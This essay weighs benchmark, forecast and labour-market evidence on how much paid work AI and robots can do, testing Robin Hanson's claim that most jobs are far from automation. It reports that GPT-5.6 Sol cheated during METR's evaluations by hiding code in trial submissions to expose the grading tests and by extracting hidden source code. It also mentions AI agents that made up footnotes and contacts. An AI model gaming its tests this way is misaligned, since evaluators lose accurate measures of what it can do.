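Husfeldt's subfield, explanations that people can understand, had supposedly come less than 0.5 percent of the way by 2017. Alexander's list includes a program that explains its choice of moves in a computer game, which he dates to 2022. That program is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because a model can write a clear and convincing explanation that has little to do with how it chose the move.

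The 2022 survey in Alexander's comparison asked experts about particular problems, and their forecasts were poor. Hanson might reply that experts are bad at abstract forecasts but good at judging particular problems, and the survey doesn't support this. Nine of its milestones were reached earlier than the median forecast and none later. ChatGPT met five of them about three months after the survey closed, when experts had expected them to take between four and ten years. The tasks experts expected to be achieved soonest were barely more likely than the others to be achieved first. Most respondents weren't twenty-year veterans judging their own specialities, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no support to the idea that researchers can reliably judge how far away a goal is.

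Long-range forecasts can quickly become outdated, as one did in mathematics, which was not among Hanson's subfields. In 2016 the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would be proving theorems worthy of top journals by 2066. In September 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026) quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem, though he still unloads the dishwasher.

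Robots have progressed more slowly. Dollar's answer of under 1 percent in 2014 implies that robotic grasping would still be below 2 percent in 2026. The 2016 panel expected robots to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, but robots missed that date. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. If he is right, a figure below 2 percent was far too low for grasping as well. But Dollar and Hall gave the lowest figures of anyone before 2017, and grasping's low ranking has held up better than Dollar's number, because software is still further behind people in grasping than in any other subfield checked here.

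## Testing software and robots on real work

Estimates of fractional progress depend on experts' memories and on how they picture human ability. A more direct method is to give software work that people do for pay and see whether the result is good enough. Testers still have to choose the work, leave out whatever they can't grade, and decide what "good enough" means. Scores depend heavily on these choices. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on one test of paid work and 2.5 percent on another.

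### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built the harder of these tests from 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes a written brief, any files needed, and the work that the professional delivered. An AI agent, a language model with tools for acting on a computer, receives the brief and files and must do the work alone. The projects include product animations, floor plans, a ring design and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". The professionals spent an average of 29 hours per project, with a median of 11.5 hours, and the projects were worth about $144,000 in total.

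Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's. It passes if most of them think it meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate", and the best published rate has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
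| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported it as 16.1 percent at the time. The November figure comes from the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so one model is well ahead of the others. With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 41.3 percent by about six points in either direction, far too little to explain the rise.

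Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories of work and ruled out 21. They dropped physical work (such as local photography), work whose results take months to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that judges couldn't inspect in a web browser (such as writing code that runs on a website's server). They also left out anything that required talking to the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. The final projects cover 23 categories and lean towards pictures, sound and video.

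A sample of all remote work might give a higher or a lower score, because these exclusions don't all favour the software. Tutoring and managing a team are probably harder for an agent than drawing a logo, but the hidden parts of a website are ordinary programming, which is what current models do best.

In 2025 the agents often failed in ways no professional would. About 18 percent of their deliveries had corrupted files and 36 percent were incomplete. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, and in some sets of architectural drawings the house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos, advertisements, written reports and interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking around a 3D model or playing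 a game.

By July 2026 the mistakes had become subtler. Fable 5's ring looked good, but a close look showed that the prongs were crudely rounded. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was a set of misshapen blocks.

Part of the rise is due to better testing. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the right software. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software. In July, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent and Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent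 under similar conditions, although Fable 5 had a larger budget. Better models must account for much of the difference.

There is also some reason to doubt the judging. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but when only one project in forty passes, two judges who pass that share at random will agree about 95 percent of the time. The judges took an average of 11 minutes to assess work that had often taken days. That is enough time to notice a corrupted file, but perhaps not to notice that an attractive image has no real work behind it.

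Replacing the judges with software would make this worse. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set its threshold to match human judges on older models. It then scored the newer GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, while human judges had scored it at 6.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing models but not for measuring how good each one is.

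### GDPval and office work

GPT-5.2's score of 71 percent comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built to cover more of the economy. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. In one, a medical equipment salesperson prepares a quote, and in another, a government clerk answers a question about a pension plan. The 1,320 tasks take a professional about seven hours each on average.

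Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie. In February 2026, the best score Brand and Burnham found was 74 percent, for GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60 percent of comparisons and tied 14 percent. By this measure, software was already about as good as experienced professionals at day-long office tasks, though the best agent failed 96 percent of freelance projects that same month.

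The two results are compatible. Most GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet, and language models work well with text, whereas most freelance projects end in something to look at or listen to. GDPval also gives the model exactly what it needs for each task, while an office worker has to find the right file among hundreds. A third test, APEX-Agents, gives models two-hour tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, along with folders full of duplicate files and documents from unrelated projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, at 30 percent. The company that made the test also deliberately made the tasks harder for models, so the extra files explain only some of the difference from GDPval.

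Brand and Burnham found some smaller faults in GDPval. About 5 percent of the tasks require a forecast for a period that has since passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

Industry analysts Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that tests shouldn't choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI affects some fields far more than others. Their own test leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, biology and finance. That selection makes sense for someone deciding which model to buy, but it is wrong for testing Hanson's claim about most jobs, because government and real estate employ a lot of people. Kan and colleagues also point out that many tasks aren't worth the price of the best model.

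### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It collects software tasks, measures or estimates how long each would take a human expert, and has a model attempt them all. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time. The model's *time horizon* is the working time at which the curve passes 50 percent.

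A model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds at only half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. As an illustration, suppose its chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1/(1 + *t*/12). It then succeeds at 80 percent of 3-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks, and it reaches 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes or less. Real curves are steeper or shallower than this one, but there is always a large gap between what a model can do half the time and what an employer could leave it to do alone.

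Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had just predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that her forecast was much too low.

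The 12-hour estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had run out of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and a test can't measure a model's ability well when the model completes nearly everything in it.

In June, METR (2026) found another problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would mark its final answer, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected result. Its measured horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted cheating attempts as successes or failures. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model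 capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities in AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The 12-hour figure from February is therefore a poor guide to the current models, which are much better than Opus 4.6.

METR's graph assumes that the longer a task takes a person, the harder it is for software. Its tasks come from software engineering, and the assumption doesn't apply well to other work. The Center for AI Safety checked whether agents on the Remote Labor Index did worse on projects that had taken people longer, and found that they didn't. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing a short piece of music. Many people nonetheless read the graph as showing how soon software will replace office workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often researchers and businesspeople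 post it online with that implication.

### Thousands of ordinary tasks

All of these tests use between a few hundred and a few thousand tasks, often chosen because they are difficult. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) instead covers more than 6,000 ordinary text tasks derived from the US government's descriptions of occupations. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 judgements of the results.

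Mertens and colleagues asked whether automation arrives as a "crashing wave", in which software suddenly becomes good at a narrow group of tasks, or a "rising tide", in which it gradually improves at nearly everything. They found very little evidence of crashing waves. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that take a person roughly an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded at more than 70 percent, so the failure rate fell by at least a quarter in 15 months.

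Hanson expects innovation to come from many small improvements and few great leaps, which fits this finding quite well. But the finding fits his forecast badly, because he assumed that many small improvements would take a long time, and they didn't take long on these tasks.

The 70 percent figure has two limitations. Mertens and colleagues included only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, and their standard was work of "minimally sufficient quality", which is lower than a lot of paid work requires.

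### When nobody writes the brief

A writer at the research group Epoch AI argued in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) that tests like GDPval are poor guides to when people will lose their jobs. Testers need tidy tasks with a clear end so they can grade them quickly, but real work is seldom like that. GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals on GDPval, yet the effect on the economy was still small.

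The small economic effect is weak evidence because diffusion is slow. The writer's trial is more persuasive. He took three tasks from the group's ordinary work, spent 30 to 60 minutes getting AI agents to attempt each one, and judged whether he would use the result. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the numbers it displayed were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The agents did worst at moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which he thought of as boring grunt work. One agent struggled to copy and paste, and another copied the main text and then made up the footnotes.

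Agents have since become much better at operating a computer. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3 percent on part of OSWorld 2.1, which tests that skill, so agents may no longer have trouble copying and pasting. The broader criticism still held when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six newer models on real tasks at Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its overall index of AI ability.

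Trials of open-ended work go further by giving the software a goal without a detailed brief. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked for them, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it didn't take the offer.

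The model could do each separate step, such as finding a supplier or writing a polite reply. But it tried to please its customers, and a shopkeeper has to refuse some of them. Newer models with better records and tools did better later that year, though reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* still talked one of them into giving away most of its stock, including a PlayStation.

In the AI Village, which AI Digest started in 2025, several models each have a computer and share a group chat, and the public can watch. The models raised about $2,000 for charity and got 23 people to come to an event in a park. While planning the event, they spent hours on a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up. They also ran an experiment on human volunteers but left out the condition they were supposed to test.

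Those were 2025 models, and an attempt in November 2026 went much better. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes telling Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, said he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan after a semester's work.

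Mollick stopped the experiment before launch because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. The trial therefore shows that the model can plan a business, but not whether it could have run this one. He suspected the business would need a few hours of human work a week. If he is right, one person could look after several such businesses, but they would still need that person.

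### Work that is easy to check

People can check some kinds of work quickly and reliably even if they couldn't do it themselves. A computer can run a program against a set of tests, and it can check every line of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into such a language in 30 hours. A computer could check that proof without anyone having to judge its style.

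How easily work can be checked affects how fast software improves at it. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt a problem many times and then adjust it to make the successful attempts more likely. They can do this millions of times at little cost if a computer can mark the attempts, but not if an experienced editor has to read each one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

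Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model read thousands of pages, had other agents check its facts, and made no major errors that Mollick could find. But he called its first version "a brutal slog", and when he asked for something beautiful, it made a children's game about ringing bells. It could fix each problem in minutes once he complained, but he had to find every one himself.

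Software is also improving at work that computers can't mark, so the evidence doesn't suggest that people will keep all of that work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, whose projects no computer can reliably mark, rose more than sixteenfold in about a year. The workers in the study by Mertens and colleagues also had to use their judgement, and they saw improvement nearly everywhere. Software's taste seems to be behind its accuracy but improving.

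A model can learn to pass an automatic check without doing the work, as when GPT-5.6 Sol tried to read the hidden tests. Tests also rarely cover everything that matters, so a programmer who relies on them alone can miss important problems.

Checking software's work costs employers money. A translator can read a machine's translation faster than she could write her own, but an engineer who has to confirm that a bridge design is safe may need to repeat most of the calculations. In that case the software has saved very little, even if its design was right.

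### Robots

There is less evidence about physical work. When Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in November 2026, it described a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96 percent of the time.

On a production line, a robot that handled one part a minute with a 96 percent success rate would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to come over each time unless it could recover by itself. At 99.9 percent, it would fail about once every two shifts, and one person could look after a whole row of robots. The trial was a proof of concept, so it doesn't show what the robot would cost per part over a year, including repairs.

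General-purpose language models can also control robots, even though developers built them mainly to handle text and code. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Anthropic reports a similar result on another simulated test, RoboDojo Sim, where Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, up from 27.6 percent for the previous version. But a simulated cup doesn't break, and programmers set its weight and grip. Robots that work well in simulation often do worse with real objects, because small errors in the simulated physics add up.

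Robots that customers pay for are better evidence, because somebody loses money when they fail. The International Federation of Robotics counted more than 4.6 million industrial robots working in factories in 2024. Most of them repeat a fixed movement on parts that arrive in a known position. They show how much work people can rearrange to suit a machine, but they are very little evidence of whether a machine could take over a job without such changes.

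Driverless taxis come closer to that. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported more than 14 million trips without a driver in 2025. Its cars share ordinary streets with people who behave unpredictably, and passengers pay for the ride. But Waymo operates only in areas it has prepared in advance, and it has remote staff who can advise a car when its software has trouble with a situation. Driving is also unusual among physical jobs because the vehicle doesn't have to handle objects.

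Humanoid robots have a short track record. The manufacturer Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over eleven months, in about 1,250 hours of running time. That is about 31 working weeks for one person, on a single task. A care worker may lift a patient, change the bed and notice that the patient seems confused, all within ten minutes, and no robot yet does such work for pay.

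### What 41.3 percent means for a worker

Fable 5.2 completed about 99 of the 240 freelance projects (41.3 percent) well enough for a client to accept, with no human help. This doesn't mean it could replace 41 percent of freelancers. If it had an independent 41.3 percent chance of success on each project, it would complete all of a freelancer's next ten projects about once in 7,000 tries. In practice its successes cluster by type of work, so it might take over nearly all the projects of a freelancer who makes simple logos but none of those of a freelancer who transcribes music.

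A client can still save a lot of human work by trying the software first if its output is easy to check. Suppose a project would take a freelancer 11.5 hours, the median in the index. The client spends 15 minutes checking the software's result and hires the freelancer if it isn't good enough, which happens 58.7 percent of the time. On average the project then takes 0.25 + 0.587 × 11.5 = 7 hours of human time, a saving of about 39 percent. If checking takes five hours, the average rises to 11.75 hours, slightly more than if the client had hired the freelancer straight away.

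The software also has to be cheap enough. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt by Fable 5.2 cost that much, each accepted project would cost $150/0.413, or about $363. The median project in the index cost a client $200 and the average was $633, so the software would be too expensive for many small jobs but well below the price of large ones. This probably overstates the software's cost, since most attempts didn't reach the $150 limit and computing keeps getting cheaper.

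The share of projects completed can also differ from the share of money earned. In 2025 Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects but earned $1,720 of the $143,991 available, or 1.2 percent, because it succeeded at cheaper ones. It completed only six projects, so the same may not be true of Fable 5.2.

The projects also begin after someone has found the client, asked what they really want and written it down, which is all part of a freelancer's job. Brand and Burnham expect that even if software scored almost perfectly on such tests, workers would first delegate to it and check what it produces, as many programmers now do, before it replaced them. On the other hand, the software gets only one attempt at each project in the index, while a human freelancer can usually send a draft and fix whatever the client dislikes. Fable 5.2 might pass many more projects if it could do the same.

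Hanson's claim is about all paid work, so the score has to be converted to a share of that work. The index doesn't fairly represent every job that people can do from home. If it did, software that could do 41.3 percent of that work would cover about 19 percent of American wages, since Dingel and Neiman estimate that those jobs pay 46 percent of all wages.

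## Reading wages, employment and spending

Software that can do a fifth of a country's paid work may in practice do very little of it. Customers' spending on AI, changes in jobs and wages, and the number of firms using the software are evidence of how much work AI has taken over. In 2026 all of these suggest that AI does a small share of paid work, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it could do.

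### What customers pay for AI

Hanson's pay-weighted share compares what machines and software earn for work with what people earn. For the newest software, the revenue of the companies that sell it is a rough guide. In December 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earned money at a rate of $30.5 billion a year, according to the figure Ajeya Cotra used for her 2026 forecasts. (Such a rate is one month's revenue multiplied by 12.)

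The International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive a little over 52 percent of the world's income. World output was about $110 trillion in 2024, so workers earned about $57 trillion. The three companies' revenue was therefore about 0.05 percent of world labour income.

Their revenue has since more than quadrupled. Anthropic's annual rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together they total about $131 billion, excluding xAI. World labour income has also grown, to about $60 trillion, so the two companies' revenue now equals about 0.22 percent of it. Cotra's middle forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion for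 all three companies, and she had forecast more aggressively after guessing far too low the year before.

Annual revenue rates are uncertain. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, but the later report implies that it was about $50 billion then too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's actual revenue from July to September at $10 billion, which is $40 billion a year. Across these figures, the share ranges only from 0.20 to 0.25 percent.

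A bigger problem is that two companies' revenue leaves out other income from machines, such as Google's AI, factory robots and the ordinary software that firms have bought for decades. According to AI Frontiers, business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 percent of GDP. If people receive 58 percent of a country's income for their work, counting that 4 percent as pay for machines would put the machines' share of the combined pay at about 6 percent. On the other hand, some of OpenAI's revenue comes from people who use ChatGPT for fun or for homework, which replaces nobody's paid work.

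### Work at a fiftieth of the price

Suppose a firm used to pay a translator $50 for a page and now pays $1 for software to translate it. The software has taken over $50 of human work, but AI revenue has risen by only $1. The same $131 billion could therefore stand for very different amounts of work:

| Software's price compared with a person's | Human work replaced, at the old price | Share of world labour income |
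|---|---|---|
| The same | $131 billion | 0.2 percent |
| A tenth | $1.3 trillion | 2 percent |
| A fiftieth | $6.6 trillion | 11 percent |

The last row is almost certainly too high. When translation costs $1 a page, firms translate many pages they would never have paid $50 for, and those pages take no work from translators. Much AI use also helps employees without replacing any of their work. In a Census Bureau survey described by Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, 44 percent of firms using AI said it supplemented or enhanced work an employee already did. Only 10 percent said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 percent said it introduced a task nobody had been doing.

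Falling prices also make revenue a poor guide to growth. If a company halves its price and its customers then use twice as much, its revenue doesn't change but its software does twice the work. The Straits Times gave "aggressive price cuts" as one reason for OpenAI's recovery in 2026, and OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed flat from the end of September to the end of November.

So a low pay-weighted share is only weak evidence against substitution.

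### Hanson's bets

Hanson has bet money on figures like these. When many people were predicting that automation would soon destroy jobs, Hanson (2014), in *AI Boom Bet Offers*, replied that if software were about to take over many more jobs, demand for software and the hardware to run it would jump. Computer and electronics hardware made up 1.56 percent of the American economy in 2012. He offered odds of 20 to 1 that their share would not exceed 5 percent by 2025.

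Hanson also bet $1,200 against $100 that labour's share of American income, then 58 percent, would not fall below 40 percent by 2025. On 1 January 2025 he reported that he had won but couldn't find the other bettor. The bet was safe because, in an economy of about $30 trillion, a fall of 18 points would shift more than $5 trillion a year away from workers. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to automation. It had already dropped from 64 percent in the decade before the bet, and Hanson didn't think automation was the main cause.

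Robin Hanson lost a later bet that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), a forecasting question about the bet, opened in August 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out, and resolved against him. By December 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together earning $4.5 billion a year by one estimate Cotra gives, and $6.4 billion by another.

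The loss counts against Hanson's view that GPT-3 was one more impressive demonstration like those of earlier decades. He misjudged how much people would pay for what came next, over a span of five years rather than centuries. But $1 billion is less than 0.002 percent of world labour income. A product can earn many times that amount and still do very little of the world's work, so the bet tested his judgement of language models much more than his forecast about most jobs.

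### Two decades without a revolution

*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Scholl and Hanson reasoned that revolutions usually grow out of earlier trends. If an automation revolution had begun, the average level of automation should have been rising, or machines should have been moving into new kinds of job.

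They found no significant change in either. Pay, employment and two published scores of how vulnerable each job was to automation explained about 15 percent of the differences in automation between jobs. Twenty-five mundane job features explained about 55 percent, and the best predictor was whether the speed of equipment set the pace of the work. Much the same features predicted automation in 2019 as in 1999, but the jobs had become more suitable for it. *No Recent Automation Revolution* suggests this happened because machines had taken over neighbouring tasks.

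The experts' reports have a weakness, which Hanson acknowledged in *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed only moderately automated in 2019, even with better machines, because everyone had got used to such machines. If the experts' standards drifted like this, automation may have increased greatly without the study detecting it.

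Scholl and Hanson also concluded that workers have "little to fear" from a future automation revolution, because jobs that became more automated had not lost pay or employment. That conclusion is too strong, because by their own account no revolution occurred in the period they studied, and we can infer little about the effects of a lot of automation from the effects of a little. Their data also end three years before ChatGPT, so the study doesn't cover more recent AI. It is good evidence that the alarm of the 2010s was premature.

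### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence since then comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks language models could do or help with. They compared employment across the groups from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

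Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Typical exposed jobs are software development and customer service. Older workers in the same occupations have no comparable gap, and employment among those aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent.

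Firms did this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Base pay hardly moved. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment held steady or rose where they mostly use it to help with a task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

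The result is sensitive to differences in education between occupations. In a separate comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers is about 18 percentage points. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how many people in each occupation went to college, it shrinks to about 9 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, so without this adjustment, anything that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. But if AI is what hurt them, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. The data can't show whether AI or something else was responsible.

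The gap is also wider in ADP's records than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged during the pandemic. But young workers in exposed jobs had returned to about their old position by November 2022, and the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. It also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer jobs.

Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would account for far fewer jobs than Hanson's "most jobs". Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. If employment among young workers in those two groups had risen by 10 percent instead of falling by 11, total employment in the sample would be at most 1.2 percent higher. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose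 by about 4 percent.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report seeing no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. They neither forecast one nor rule it out, and they say they don't know whether the trend for young workers will speed up, level off or reverse.

### Other causes and other countries

Other researchers have found an earlier cause or no effect. A review by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes work by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT. They blame rising interest rates. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, using a public survey of households, found that unemployment had risen less among workers in exposed occupations. That survey includes too few 23-year-old programmers to show much about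 them, so it doesn't contradict the payroll result, but it does make a broad loss of jobs unlikely.

Comparing firms should reveal more than comparing occupations, because two firms in the same business face the same interest rates, but the results conflict. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, reports that Hosseini and Lichtinger found that American firms had fewer young workers after adopting AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in entry-level hiring between Danish firms that did and didn't adopt it. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, in more recent work described by Noahpinion, found that firms that adopt more AI tend to hire more people, including beginners.

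None of these firms adopted AI at random. A growing firm has money for both new software and new staff, so AI use and employment can rise together even if the software replaces people. An adopter might also take customers from a rival that then cuts jobs, and a study of adopters would miss those cuts.

*The Economist* estimated that AI had created about a million American jobs, according to Noahpinion, while employers had attributed about 200,000 lay-offs to it since mid-2023. Many of the new jobs are in building data centres. Average hourly earnings in electrical-equipment manufacturing rose by more than 13 percent in the year to June 2026. Such a fast rise is a sign that AI's growth still depends on scarce human workers, though the building boom could end.

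Radiology shows that the number of people employed in a job can be a poor guide to what software can do. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they did. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet hospitals are short of radiologists.

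### How many firms and workers use AI

According to the Census Bureau figures in the Brookings review, fewer than a fifth of American firms were using AI in any capacity, and even fewer used it directly to produce goods and services. Surveys of workers give higher numbers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which nearly 50 percent of American workers used AI.

The meaning of "use" varies widely in these surveys. Chandar compared two earlier estimates of the share of firms that had adopted AI, one close to 10 percent and the other about 44 percent. The lower estimate came from a Census survey that asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A shop that used AI only for its accounts might answer no. The higher estimate came from the payments company Ramp, which counted AI subscriptions among its own customers, who may be unusually keen on new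 technology.

As a rough illustration, if half of all employees used AI, it did a tenth of their work, and they earned average pay, AI would be doing 5 percent of all paid work through them. That leaves out systems that run without an employee operating them, such as customer service chatbots. But a tenth is a generous guess for people who may only use AI to tidy up an email.

### Weak software or slow firms?

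Suppose software does 4 percent of a country's paid work. Employment, wages and AI revenue could look the same whether it can do 5 percent or 40 percent cheaply enough to be worth using. If it can do 5 percent, firms already use it for most of the work it can do, and Hanson could still be right that software has a very long way to go. If it can do 40 percent, firms use it for only a tenth of that work. Most of the remaining delay would then come from managers, contracts and habits, and Hanson would be badly wrong about the technology.

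The economist Jason Furman thinks the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which he ran from 2013 to 2017, is in the second position. The council has a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with today's AI could do most of what it did when he ran it. He also thinks AI could do 95 percent of the job he had there as a junior in the 1990s. If he is right, a great deal of substitution is already possible in that office, but no employment figure shows it yet.

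But Furman thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office that hires similar people, are much safer, because they spend their days running meetings and building coalitions. Exposure scores would probably miss this difference. The Argument points out that the most common scores are based on what AI could do rather than how people use it. The 2023 OpenAI study that introduced one of these scores found that 19 percent of jobs could have at least half of their tasks exposed, which is not a forecast that those jobs will disappear.

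New firms would help distinguish weak software from slow adoption, because they have no existing staff to retrain or dismiss. If software could cheaply do 40 percent of the work in an industry, firms founded this year should need far fewer people than their older rivals for the same sales, and should be able to charge less. If new firms hire about as many people as old ones did at the same stage, the software is probably too weak to replace many workers.

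The timing of changes in AI use would also help show whether the models' weaknesses or firms' own habits are limiting it. When a much better model comes out, firms that already have AI can switch to it in days. Their use should jump soon afterwards if the old model's weaknesses were the obstacle, but climb at about the same pace whatever AI companies release if habits were. Chandar favours a continuous measure of adoption, such as the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that each firm's models process. Such a measure would show these jumps far better than a yes-or-no survey.

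He also suggests an experiment in which an AI company gives discounts to randomly chosen firms and researchers follow their hiring for months or years. The random choice would keep growing firms from distorting the result. If firms with the discount used much more AI and hired fewer people for the same output, price or hesitation had been holding back software that was already good enough to replace workers. If they used more AI but still needed the same staff, the software would be helping people without replacing them.

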